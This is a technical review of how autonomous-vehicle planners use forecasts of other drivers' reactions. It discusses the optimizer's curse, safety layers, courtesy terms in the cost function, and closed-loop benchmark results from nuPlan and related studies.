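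Real datasets have gaps of this kind because skilled drivers keep to a narrow range of positions. *Driving into the Future* (2023) notes that planners learn from expert paths aligned with the center of the lane. The paper used a world model to generate scenes in which the car was off center, and an existing planner could not recover. That experiment concerns the robot's own driving, but a predictor trained on the same paths would also have few examples of how people react to an off-center car.

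Some planners are meant to produce plans that are not in their training data. *Predictive Planner for Autonomous Driving with Consistency Models* (2025) describes one that generates paths for the robot and the surrounding vehicles together. In one example, the robot accelerates and nudges into the left lane because the planner predicts that the car there will slow down. The paper also claims that the planner produces high-quality paths to goals that are absent from its data. The robot's path to a new goal may well be smooth and efficient, but if no one made that maneuver in the recordings, they can't be used to check whether another driver would slow down for it.

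### The optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the top-scoring plan can be optimistic even when the predictor's errors average to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it applies to anyone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value.

Let vᵢ be the true average value of plan i and eᵢ the planner's estimate of it. Let c be the plan with the highest estimate and b the plan that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

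e_c − v_c ≥ e_c − v_b ≥ e_b − v_b

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than c. The last quantity is the error for one fixed plan, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The planner's average error for its chosen plan is therefore at least zero and usually positive.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that n plans have the same true value and that the planner's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average overestimate for the best-looking plan is

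∫ x · n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x) dx

where f is the standard normal density and F(x) is the probability of an error below x. The result is 0.56 for 2 plans, 0.85 for 3 and 1.54 for 10. For 20 plans it is 1.87, so the planner overrates its choice by nearly two standard deviations, although it rates every individual plan correctly on average. A wider search makes this worse, because it gives the planner more chances to find a large error.

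Choosing among twenty equally good plans with independent errors is close to the worst case for overestimation. If some plans are clearly better than others, the planner more often picks a plan for its real merits. In their correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. The average overestimate is 0.85 when the values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than first reported as the options move further apart.

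The curse is also weaker when the plans' errors are correlated. Suppose two equally good plans are each overrated or underrated by 1, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one plan is overrated 75 percent of the time, and the planner overrates its choice by 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero. Twenty slightly different ways of entering the same gap in traffic all depend on the same forecast of the other driver, so a planner choosing among them may be only slightly more likely to overrate its choice than if it had considered just one.

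The curse is more damaging when some plans are much less familiar than others, because the planner tends to choose the plans whose outcomes are predicted least accurately. Suppose it considers ten familiar plans, with prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2, and ten unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 2. If all 20 are equally good, the planner will choose an unfamiliar plan more than 99 percent of the time and overrate it by about 3. Even if the unfamiliar plans are all worse by 2, it will choose one nearly three times in four.

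Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate toward the value one expected beforehand, with larger shifts for less reliable estimates. Suppose the true values of plans vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate whose error has standard deviation s should then be multiplied by 1/(1 + s²). If s is 0.2 for a familiar plan and 2 for an unfamiliar one, the planner would keep 96 percent of the familiar plan's estimate but only 20 percent of the unfamiliar plan's. An unfamiliar plan that appears worth 3 would count as 0.6 and rank below a familiar plan that appears worth 0.7, which would count as 0.67.

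This correction can block a safe but rare plan, but an unusual plan can still be chosen if its estimate is high enough or if tests have shown that the predictor handles it well. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for the correction should come from in practice. Recordings provide little information about the size of errors for plans that nobody followed. The correction also assumes that errors average to zero, which they won't if the training data omit collisions.

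### Adding bad outcomes

When training data lack collisions, the obvious remedy is to add some, as the 2026 study did. But if crashes make up 41 percent of the training samples and follow only one in a thousand comparable moments on the road, the model will greatly overstate their probability. Ma and colleagues note that engineers who oversample rare events must recalibrate the model's probabilities.

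If the clips are otherwise representative, the recalibration multiplies the predicted odds of a crash by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds, which is about 0.001/0.69, or 0.0014. A forecast of 50 percent would become 0.14 percent, and one of 99 percent would become only 12 percent. The neutral world model generates one video per plan rather than a probability that engineers could adjust in this way, so they would need many videos to estimate how often a plan ends badly. Each video takes about 23 seconds to generate on a single graphics processor, which is already too slow for driving in real time.

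False alarms would also be common relative to real collisions. If one moment in a thousand led to a crash, a model with the new model's detection rate of 86 percent and a false-collision rate of 1 percent would produce about ten false alarms for each real one. The study measured false collisions only on routine clips, and near misses are probably a harder test.

Adding accidents to the training data doesn't directly penalize rare plans, but it can still make the planner reject safe ones. Suppose a bold but usually safe merge appears in 100 routine clips and 500 crash clips, because the engineers collected crashes on purpose. The model would then predict that five out of six such merges end in a crash. To avoid this, the engineers would need recordings of unusual plans that worked as well as ones that failed.

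Other researchers generate the bad outcomes instead of collecting them. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) argues that predictors underestimate adversarial behavior because it is rare in the data. The researchers train a model on normal behavior, then bias it during planning toward futures in which someone collides with the car as it follows the candidate plan. The planner computes the expected cost over a mixture of normal and adversarial forecasts. The mixture is meant to avoid the extreme caution of planners that put almost no weight on normal behavior.

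The robot's decision depends heavily on how much weight the mixture gives the adversarial forecasts. In the earlier merge, 99 percent of drivers would yield and going is worth 10 or −20. If the adversarial driver never yields, the robot will still go as long as the adversarial forecasts have less than about a third of the weight. If a collision is worth −200 instead of −20, the limit is less than 4 percent. The method doesn't penalize a plan for being rare, but it can reject safe plans that pass close to other people, because a small change in someone's path is enough to cause a collision.

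*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning* (2023) trains a forecaster to predict futures in which the planner's choices work out badly, and trains the planner to perform well in those futures. In a crowd simulator, this planner scored better on the planning objective and had fewer collisions than one designed around ordinary forecasts, whether the researchers tested them against ordinary or adversarial forecasts. These results are encouraging, but the paper describes the planner as conservative, and the tests don't show how it would perform in a real crowd that is willing to make room.

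### Staying close to familiar plans

To deal with unfamiliar plans, a designer can have the software detect them and refuse to rely on its forecasts. One method estimates how probable each plan would be for a human driver and rejects any plan below a threshold:

p(R | past) < δ

The estimate has to depend on the situation, because drivers often change lanes but rarely do so with a truck alongside. The threshold would reject many of the plans that are overrated because of the optimizer's curse, but it would also reject safe plans that people rarely need. If drivers pulled onto the shoulder in only one in 10,000 recorded situations of a certain kind, a threshold of one in 1,000 would prevent the robot from pulling over in such a situation to let an ambulance pass.

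Ma and colleagues suggest that a robot that rejects a plan for lack of evidence could revise it, gather more information, wait, or abandon the maneuver if it has a feasible backup. At a junction, for example, it might creep forward until it can see past a parked van. But waiting is not always safe, and the backup may itself be a rare plan. Ma and colleagues also warn that a system can fail to act because it keeps considering more hazards, and they propose that tests count unnecessary delays as well as unsafe decisions.

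A softer approach is to let the planner choose unusual plans but make them pay for being unusual:

score(R) = expected value of R + λ · log p(R | past)

With λ set to 1, a plan that a human driver would follow 30 percent of the time loses 1.2 from its score, and a plan with a probability of one in a thousand loses 6.9. The rare plan must therefore score more than 5.7 higher before the penalty to be chosen. An emergency swerve that avoids a loss of 20 would be chosen, but a safe, unusual merge that saves a little time would not. A reckless plan would also be chosen if prediction errors raised its score by enough. INTERACT, the autoregressive planner mentioned earlier, includes a related limit called a trust region.

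Neither approach makes a familiar plan safe. Drivers often push in after another driver waves, so pushing in will look familiar even when the wave, the hidden common cause, is absent. Ma and colleagues make the related argument that calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent at all.

### Error margins for the plan in question

Engineers can estimate how wrong the predictor tends to be when the robot follows a plan, instead of how rare the plan is. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, do this for a robot among pedestrians. They use conformal prediction, which turns a sample of past errors into a safety margin.

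Suppose a predictor's error is at most 0.4 meters in about 950 of 1,000 test cases. If the next error comes from the same distribution, there is about a 95 percent chance that it will also be at most 0.4 meters. The planner can then keep the robot an extra 0.4 meters from each predicted position. This method works for any predictor and any shape of error distribution. But a margin based on people walking without a robot may be wrong once a robot joins them, and changing the robot's plan can also change how they walk.

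Huang and colleagues therefore recalculate the margins for the plan in question. The planner first makes a plan with no margins. The software simulates pedestrians reacting to a robot that follows this plan, measures the predictor's errors in those simulations, and sets new margins. The planner then plans again with these margins, and the process repeats until the plan and margins settle or the software reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The predictor receives only past movements, so the robot's plan affects the margins but not the central forecast.

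Fresh simulations also partly protect against the optimizer's curse. The planner may have chosen a plan because the original forecast was mistakenly favorable to it, but the software measures the new errors after that choice. The protection is incomplete because the planner may choose a different plan once it has the new margins.

The table shows results from 100 simulated trials with ten pedestrians. The adaptive method updates its margins from recent observations as the robot moves. Success means reaching the goal without a collision. Coverage is the share of predictions in which a pedestrian stayed within the margin for all five time steps (1.25 seconds).

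| Margins | Steps between plans | Success (%) | Coverage (%) | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 5 | 99 | 85 | 11.35 |
| Adaptive | 5 | 98 | 91 | 11.66 |
| Calibrated for the plan | 5 | 98 | 93 | 11.12 |
| Fixed in advance | 1 | 100 | 82 | 11.25 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 96 | 96 | 12.95 |
| Calibrated for the plan | 1 | 97 | 90 | 11.33 |

Calibrating for the plan gave higher coverage than the fixed margins without slowing the robot much. It did not increase the success rate, and the success rates differed by only a few trials. The fixed margins already exceeded the intended minimum coverage of 75 percent, so ignoring the pedestrians' reactions to the robot did little measurable harm in this test.

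The formal safety guarantee is also weaker than the coverage figures suggest. If the process settles and a feasible plan exists, the probability that the robot avoids all N pedestrians over T time steps is at least

1 − αNT

where α is the allowed error rate for one pedestrian at one step. With the experiment's values of 0.05, 10 and 5, the result is −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A 95 percent guarantee for the whole crowd would require α to be 0.001, and therefore much larger margins and at least 999 calibration errors for each time step.

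Large margins can leave the robot with no feasible plan. The software then falls back on an earlier plan, and the guarantee lapses if the robot follows that plan for more than five steps. Large margins could therefore block a safe plan through a crowded space, whether or not the plan is rare. But the method has no general preference for familiar plans, because the margins for an unusual plan will be small if the predictor is accurate for it.

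The method depends heavily on the simulated pedestrians. Huang and colleagues control them with ORCA, an algorithm that chooses velocities that let everyone reach their goals without colliding. They use ORCA in both the calibration runs and the final tests, so the pedestrians in the two match well, but real people may be less attentive or less willing to move aside. In traffic, engineers would need simulated drivers who sometimes refuse to yield, including when a car follows a plan that no one has tried. As with the paired simulations discussed earlier, simulated drivers trained only on ordinary recordings would reproduce the gaps in those recordings.

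## The view that a robot should not rely on people giving way

Even if a predictor has none of the faults described so far and correctly forecasts that the other driver will brake if the robot pushes in, some researchers would still limit how far the planner can rely on that forecast. One reason is safety, since wrongly predicting that a driver will yield can cause a collision, while wrongly predicting that they won't delays the robot by a few seconds. Another is consideration for the driver, who may give way only because the robot left them no choice. Most planners don't penalize a plan for this.

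### Two reasons for restraint

If merging is worth 1, waiting 0 and a collision −1,000, and a collision follows whenever the other driver refuses to yield, the robot should merge only when the chance of yielding is above 99.9 percent. Suppose the true chance is 99.5 percent but the predicted chance is 99.95 percent. The robot merges and loses 4 on average. If the true chance is 99.95 percent and the predicted chance is 99.5 percent, the robot waits and misses an average gain of 0.5. Overestimating the chance of yielding is therefore about eight times as harmful here as underestimating it by the same amount. Such an overestimate is also hard to rule out, because engineers would need to observe about 3,000 comparable merges without a single refusal to be 95 percent confident that drivers refuse less than once in 1,000.

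*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why a planner with a probabilistic model of people can't ensure safety on its own. Such a planner makes collisions unlikely but doesn't rule them out, its model may miss rare but dangerous behavior, and it usually runs too slowly to react when someone suddenly acts contrary to the prediction.

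One argument against relying on people to give way is that it is inconsiderate, even when nobody crashes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observe in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that as planners get better at modeling people, their driving goes from too conservative to too aggressive, with cars cutting people off or inching into intersections to go first. A planner that correctly predicts that people will brake doesn't take their inconvenience into account unless its designers include it in the objective.

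Common scores don't measure the burden on people who give way to the robot. According to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), nuPlan's closed-loop score combines time to collision, progress, comfort and compliance with the speed limit. It also penalizes collisions that are the robot's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. Making another driver brake hard to let the robot in doesn't lower the robot's score unless the cars come dangerously close.

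Wrongly predicting that people will yield therefore needs a different correction from rightly predicting it when yielding burdens them. If the driver doesn't brake as predicted, a better predictor would have kept the robot out of the lane. If the driver does brake, the robot gets in, and a test that scores only progress and collisions counts this as a success. The planner's optimism, as defined earlier, is zero in that case, and a better predictor would only raise the predicted probability that the driver brakes.

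### Forecasts that leave out the robot's influence

The simplest way to keep a planner from relying on people giving way is to give it forecasts that don't depend on its plan. PDM-Closed, a planner by Dauner and colleagues, does this by assuming that others keep a constant velocity. Suppose another car is 30 meters from a merge point and traveling at 15 meters per second, so the forecast puts it there in two seconds. If the robot would be entering the lane at that moment, the planner rejects the merge, even if almost every driver would slow down. It merges only when the gap is big enough without anyone slowing down.

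Dauner and colleagues chose this forecast because it was simple and effective, and Distelzweig and colleagues note in their INTERACT paper that the strongest nuPlan planners that reason about other road users still use it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, leave out the robot's influence more deliberately. They assume the person expects the robot to keep clear, so the robot is solely responsible for avoiding a collision. The robot benefits if the person also moves aside, but its plan doesn't depend on that. They consider this reasonable for small drones that work in a building without disturbing the people there.

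A learned unconditioned predictor restrains the planner less. In the earlier merge example, it predicted a 26 percent chance of yielding, so the planner still relies on some cooperation.

Constant-velocity forecasts don't assume that people will cooperate with the robot, but they can be optimistic in other ways. For example, they predict that a car ahead will keep its speed even when it is about to brake. Leung and colleagues simulated a robot that assumed the human's car would keep its current speed and heading. The human's car then curved into the robot's lane. The robot updated its forecast at every step, but each new forecast was still a straight line. By the time a forecast showed the danger, the robot could no longer guarantee that it would avoid a collision, and the cars collided.

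PDM-Closed has an emergency override that brakes if its best plan leads to a predicted collision within two seconds. But the override uses the same forecast, so it offers little protection against a driver who suddenly turns.

### A safety layer that keeps an escape available

Leung and colleagues let the planner use any forecast and add a separate layer between the planner and the car's controls. This layer checks whether the car could still avoid a collision if the human did the worst thing possible, and makes no prediction of what the human will do.

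Before the car drives, the software computes a value V for each combination of the two cars' relative position, heading and speeds. V is the smallest distance that would ever separate the cars if the human did everything possible to cause a collision and the robot did everything possible to avoid one. A value of 0.5 means half a meter would remain, and −0.3 means the cars would overlap by 30 centimeters. The situations with V at or below zero form the backward reachable set, in which a determined human could force a collision. The computation took about 70 hours, but on the road the car only has to look up the result.

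The layer then applies a simple rule 100 times a second:

if V > 0.05, follow the plan

if V ≤ 0.05, stay as close to the plan as possible, using only commands that keep V from falling

This is less cautious than avoiding every place the human could reach, because V accounts for the robot's ability to react later. Suppose the robot approaches a merge point at 8 meters per second and can brake at 6 meters per second squared, so it needs 5.3 meters to stop. Until it is that close, it can drive as if the other driver will yield, because it can still stop if they don't.

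Leung and colleagues tested the layer on a full-size robot car at about 8 meters per second. The robot car and a virtual car that a person steered with a joystick started side by side and had to swap lanes. Sometimes the person swerved carelessly toward the robot car. With the layer, the robot car braked or swerved only as much as needed. A cruder version that abandoned the plan and took the most evasive action available was slightly safer by the researchers' measure, but it made the car brake heavily and swerve far outside its lane.

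The guarantee did not fully hold, because V dropped below zero in all the tests. The computation assumed that the robot could change its steering instantly, but turning the wheels from one limit to the other took about two seconds. In one test, V fell from 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to more than 0.5 might have given the wheels enough time to turn, but then the robot could not have swapped lanes even if the human was driving carefully. The layer was also too cautious about the human, who could make the robot swerve just by driving slightly off center in their own lane. Leung and colleagues concede that absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic.

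Later work mostly tries to reduce this caution. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes two ways to do so: the planner can predict when the safety layer will intervene and plan around it, or the layer can adjust what it guards against as the robot learns more about the person. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the second. The robot learns during the drive which movements to expect from each vehicle, so it gives an aggressive driver more space than a calm one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a layer that also accounts for what the robot will learn about the other driver's intent during the encounter. This made the layer less conservative in scenarios from Waymo's recorded traffic.

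These refinements make the layer depend partly on prediction again. If the layer stops guarding against a swerve because a driver has seemed calm, its protection depends on that inference being right. Neither the original layer nor the refinements stop the robot from being inconsiderate, since it can force someone to brake hard while always keeping an escape open for itself.

### Wider forecasts for people who defy the model

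Fisac and colleagues keep the forecast but have the robot monitor how well it is working. Their model assumes that a person in situation x is more likely to choose an action u if it has a high value Q, for instance because it leads straight to a known goal:

P(u | x) = exp(β · Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, u′))

The sum is over all available actions u′. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model, whereas earlier researchers treated it as a measure of how rational the person is. When β is high, the forecast is a narrow path to the goal, but when β is zero, every action is equally likely and the forecast spreads out in all directions. The robot considers several values of β and updates their probabilities after each step the person takes.

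Suppose a person can walk straight ahead, with Q = 0, or veer left or right, with Q = −1 for each. The robot initially assigns equal probability to β = 3 and β = 0, so it gives walking straight a 62 percent chance. If the person walks straight, the chance for the next step rises to 75 percent. If they veer left, it falls to 40 percent, then to 34 percent after a second step to the left, which is close to a random guess. The robot now leaves more space, even though it can't identify why the person is veering.

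The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1 percent. Fisac and colleagues approximate the risk of a whole path by the risk at its most dangerous moment, and admit that this is optimistic. A path with ten moments at 0.9 percent each would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9 percent. They rely on replanning to correct for this before the robot gets too close to a person.

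The method was tested on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone flying among them. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, adapting its confidence made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the drone with adaptive confidence almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than drones with fixed high or low confidence. When people headed for an unknown goal, the adaptive drone kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recordings, nobody could make room for the drone, so the tests don't show what it would have gained by expecting people to do so.

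Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made the method fast enough for several people at once. They simulate many possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor, which lets the robot update its forecasts 125 times a second, though the forecasts still do not depend on the robot's plan. They demonstrated the method with a real robot moving among several people. One of their planners adds a large penalty when the chance of a collision at a given moment reaches 10 percent, a much looser limit than the 1 percent used by Fisac and colleagues.

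Designers could apply the same idea to a plan-conditioned predictor by widening its forecast when a driver doesn't slow down as predicted. The robot would then rely on the driver yielding until their behavior gave it reason not to. But that evidence may come late. A driver may keep to their lane for ten seconds, as the model predicted. This raises the robot's confidence in the model but is little evidence of whether the driver will brake when the robot cuts in.

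### A charge for the burden on other drivers

Sun and colleagues address considerateness directly by changing what the planner minimizes. For a robot plan R and the human's response H, the cost becomes

C(R, H) = C_self(R, H) + λ · max{0, C_H(R, H) − C_alt}

C_self covers the robot's safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_H is the human's cost, measured in much the same terms, and C_alt is what the human's cost would have been in a more favorable situation. The robot's total cost also includes the difference between C_H and C_alt, multiplied by a weight λ.

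The table shows a made-up merge in which the human's cost would be 2 if the robot left them undisturbed. The predictor is correct about all three plans, and none leads to a collision.

| Plan | Robot's own cost | Human's cost | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close, human brakes hard | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| Speed up, merge with a larger gap | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
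| Merge behind the human | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A selfish robot cuts in close. With λ at 1, the robot leaves a larger gap when it merges, and with λ at 5, it merges behind the human. Sun and colleagues saw similar changes in simulation. More courteous robots left larger gaps, and when the human was driving faster, the courteous robot merged behind. At an intersection, a selfish robot turned left at once and made an oncoming driver brake, while a courteous one waited.

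Subtracting C_alt prevents the robot from being penalized for trouble it didn't cause, such as a driver's delay behind a slow truck. Taking the maximum with zero means the robot gets no reward for making the human better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The choice of alternative can reverse the robot's decision. The alternative can be a world without the robot, one where the robot does everything it can to help the human, or one where it continues as before. In one simulation, a human wants to turn right into the path of a robot coming from the left. If the alternative is that the robot continues as before, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so the robot is not penalized for going first. Under either of the other two, it brakes and lets the human turn. Designers who choose the alternative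 are in effect deciding who has priority, and a generous one may make the robot stop for drivers who were supposed to wait.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive this way. They fitted cost functions with and without the courtesy term to 100 recorded lane changes on a California highway, then used them to plan 53 others. The version with courtesy produced paths much closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. This suggests that drivers take others into account, though a driver worried about being hit from behind would also leave more room.

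Sun and colleagues say that the term's λ is difficult to set, and that copying its value from human drivers may not produce the car people want. The term also depends on the forecast. Sun and colleagues assume that the robot knows the human's objective and that the human responds as well as possible. If a predictor forecasts that a driver will brake early and gently, when they will really brake late and hard, the term will penalize cutting in too little. A forecast that ignores the robot's plan doesn't help either, because it leaves out any braking that the plan causes.

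Other researchers measure the burden on people differently. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the other driver would behave with and without the robot. This measure counts any change in behavior, including one that helps the driver. *A Lightweight Crowd Model for Robot Social Navigation* (2025) has a robot minimize its "invasiveness", which is lower where there are few pedestrians and when the robot matches their velocity.

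*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) applies a similar penalty to the choice of route. It simulates traffic with and without a vehicle and penalizes the vehicle for the travel time it adds for everyone else. If a shortcut saves the vehicle 60 seconds but delays 200 others by 2 seconds each, the penalty is 400 seconds, and the shortcut isn't worth taking if everyone's time is weighted equally. Sun and colleagues' robot was courteous to only one driver, and adding up delays this way could extend that courtesy to many. But running a second simulation for every vehicle is easier when planning a route than during a merge.

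### The cost of never counting on others

Critics reply that people do make room for one another, and that a robot that never counts on this also burdens people. It holds up the drivers behind it and may freeze in dense traffic. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) includes this burden in its courtesy term, so waiting too long for a gap counts as inconsiderate. The term penalizes the robot by the squared difference between the speed limit and the speed of the driver behind. If the limit is 30 meters per second and the robot slows that driver to 25, the penalty is 25 at each step.

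Excessive caution may also provoke risky behavior. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including six cases where the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. When the Waymo did make a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious. In one case, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane because it wasn't qualified to drive there. A car that tried to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell onto the road below.

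This is weak evidence about reliance on yielding. A routing error had sent the car onto the freeway, and a human driver who stopped for a pedestrian might have been hit from behind too. Waymo also estimates that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, so any risks from its caution have not outweighed the benefits of its driving overall.

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) examines how people respond at an intersection to automated cars with different policies. When the car didn't yield, people generally waited for it to pass. When it yielded, they accelerated early, braked and waited, then accelerated again. A car that gives way can evidently leave people unsure who is going first. But the expected pattern of braking and waiting appeared in only 19 of the 31 groups, so a robot could not safely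 rely on it.

The proposals differ in how much reliance on yielding they allow:

| Proposal | Can the robot begin a plan that needs someone to yield? | Does the plan's score include the burden on that person? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity forecasts | No | No |
| Safety layer | Yes, while it can still escape | No |
| Confidence-based widening | Only with a plan-conditioned predictor | No |
| Courtesy term | Yes, if the benefit exceeds the charge | Yes |

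A designer could combine a plan-conditioned predictor with a courtesy term and a safety layer. The robot could then rely on other people to save it time, but not to prevent a collision. It would still have trouble in a merge so tight that it has to give up its escape route before the other driver has made room. A strict safety layer would block that merge, and a looser one would allow it at some risk of a collision.

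*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) explicitly accepts some risk. Its car tries to persuade a human driver to let it go first at an intersection, and plans so that the chance of breaking its safety constraint over the next five seconds stays below 2 percent. This limit addresses the safety argument if the forecast used to calculate that chance is right, but it doesn't address considerateness, because the plan is meant to get the other driver to give way.

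## Where the views part, and what closed-loop tests show

Supporters of plan-conditioned prediction expect it to get a robot through traffic faster without hitting anyone, while critics expect it to make the robot push in where it ought to wait. Closed-loop tests can check both claims because they show what happens when the robot acts. Researchers have run several since 2023, mostly in the nuPlan simulator. Conditioning often raised the scores, though not always because the planner anticipated other drivers' reactions better. Some planners collided even though their predictors had no future leak. The simulated drivers usually brake for any car that gets in front of them, which makes optimism hard to detect.

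### Driving with and without plan-conditioned forecasts

The tree planner DTPP (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) searches in two stages. It first considers up to 30 candidate plans that follow nearby lanes at different speeds for the next three seconds. A network forecasts how the ten nearest road users would respond to each plan, and a learned cost function ranks the results. The planner keeps the best five plans, extends each to eight seconds in six ways, and repeats the forecasting and ranking. A mask inside the network makes the forecast for each moment depend only on the plan up to that moment, which should prevent a future leak.

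Huang and colleagues measured the value of conditioning by swapping in a predictor that did not receive the plan and leaving the rest of the planner unchanged. Two other teams have since made similar comparisons.

One of these papers, *HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), describes a planner in which a network proposes three plans. For each plan, a second network forecasts which parts of the road other people will occupy over the next three seconds. A tree search then makes small changes to the plan's steering and acceleration to find a version that avoids the occupied areas and stays close to the original proposal.

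The third planner is INTERACT, by Distelzweig and colleagues. It combines the robot's lane and the neighboring lanes with five target speeds, then picks five plans, called "anchors", that differ as much as possible from one another. Each anchor represents a broad intention, such as a quick lane change. SMART, an autoregressive model, predicts the reaction to each anchor once, with the robot's tokens overwritten as described earlier. The planner then tries 240 variations of each anchor against that single forecast, assuming that people react to the robot's apparent intention rather than its exact path.

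The table gives each planner's score out of 100 with and without conditioning.

| Planner and test | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| DTPP, 200 scenarios, others react | 84.1 | 89.8 |
| DTPP, 200 scenarios, others replay the recording | 84.0 | 89.6 |
| HYPE, 200 scenarios, others react | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| HYPE, 200 scenarios, others replay the recording | 89.4 | 90.0 |
| INTERACT, hard scenarios, others react | 85.5 | 85.4 |
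| INTERACT, 30 lane changes, others react | 84.7 | 89.1 |

DTPP had the largest gain, but the gain was the same when the other vehicles replayed a recording. Those vehicles can't react to the robot, so better forecasts of their reactions can't be the reason. The plan-conditioned forecasts were also slightly less accurate, with an average error of 0.36 meters over three seconds compared with 0.34, so accuracy doesn't explain the gain either. Huang and colleagues trained the predictor together with the cost function, and training the two separately lowered the reactive score to 81.9. Perhaps conditioning on the plan makes the forecasts more useful to the cost function, even if they are less accurate, but the experiment doesn't test this.

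In the reactive test of HYPE, conditioning reduced the collision rate from 1.5 to 0.5 percent (from three collisions to one). In the replay test, HYPE had four collisions with or without conditioning. One would expect this pattern if conditioning helped the planner anticipate reactions, but a difference of two collisions could easily be chance. PDM-Closed, with its constant-velocity forecasts, scored 91.5 on the same reactive scenarios, slightly more than HYPE.

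INTERACT's lane changes provide the clearest evidence that conditioning helps when the robot has to influence someone. Without conditioning, the robot made 6.1 points less progress along its route, while its collision and time-to-collision scores stayed the same. Conditioning therefore made the robot faster, as the argument about frozen robots predicts. It made almost no difference on the hard scenarios, most of which don't depend on influencing others.

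### What happens when the search outruns the forecast

INTERACT also provides some direct evidence of a search exploiting its predictor. Suppose an anchor merges 12 meters ahead of another car, and the model predicts that the driver will slow down gently. If the search moves the merge 4 meters closer to that car, the forecast stays the same. The closer merge may look better only because the planner hasn't predicted how the driver would react to it.

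The trust region is meant to limit this. For a variation R of anchor A, the planner maximizes

S(R, forecast for A) − λ · (average distance between R and A)

where S measures safety, progress and comfort. With λ at its usual value of 0.1, a variation that is 2 meters from its anchor on average loses 0.2 from its score.

When Distelzweig and colleagues set λ to zero, progress on the hard scenarios rose by 4.0 points, but the share of scenarios that passed the time-to-collision check fell by 6.3 points. It fell by 6.7 points on the lane changes, or two scenarios out of 30. They call the resulting plans "overconfident". The predictor was the same in every version, so the extra risk came from letting the search move further from the plans it had forecasts for. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced progress without making the robot safer.

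This protection could be weaker when the forecast for an anchor contains a collision, because the planner then drops the penalty so that the search can look for a plan that avoids the collision. As a result, the search can move furthest from the anchor, where the forecast is least reliable, when the margin for error is small.

Adding more anchors had a similar effect. With more than five, the robot made slightly more progress on the hard scenarios but caused more collisions. This fits the optimizer's curse, but Distelzweig and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the extra anchors were mostly riskier maneuvers. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

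### Perfect forecasts and better candidates

If bad forecasts were the main limit on planners' performance, replacing them with correct ones should help a great deal. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig and colleagues tested this with DTPP and other planners that combine prediction and planning. In the replay tests, they replaced the forecasts with the other vehicles' recorded paths. In the reactive tests, they used the simulator's traffic rule to calculate how vehicles would respond to the robot's plan. They also tested each planner without forecasts.

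The table shows the reactive results on the standard scenarios and on the 80 harder ones, which come from the interPlan benchmark. DIPP starts from a network's proposed plan and adjusts it to lower a cost function that depends on the forecasts. One version of DIPP gets its forecasts and initial plan from GameFormer's full network, and the other gets them from a simpler version of that network.

| Planner and scenarios | Own forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
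|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP, standard | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 |
| DTPP, interPlan | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| GameFormer with DIPP, standard | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 |
| GameFormer with DIPP, interPlan | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| DIPP, standard | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| DIPP, interPlan | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

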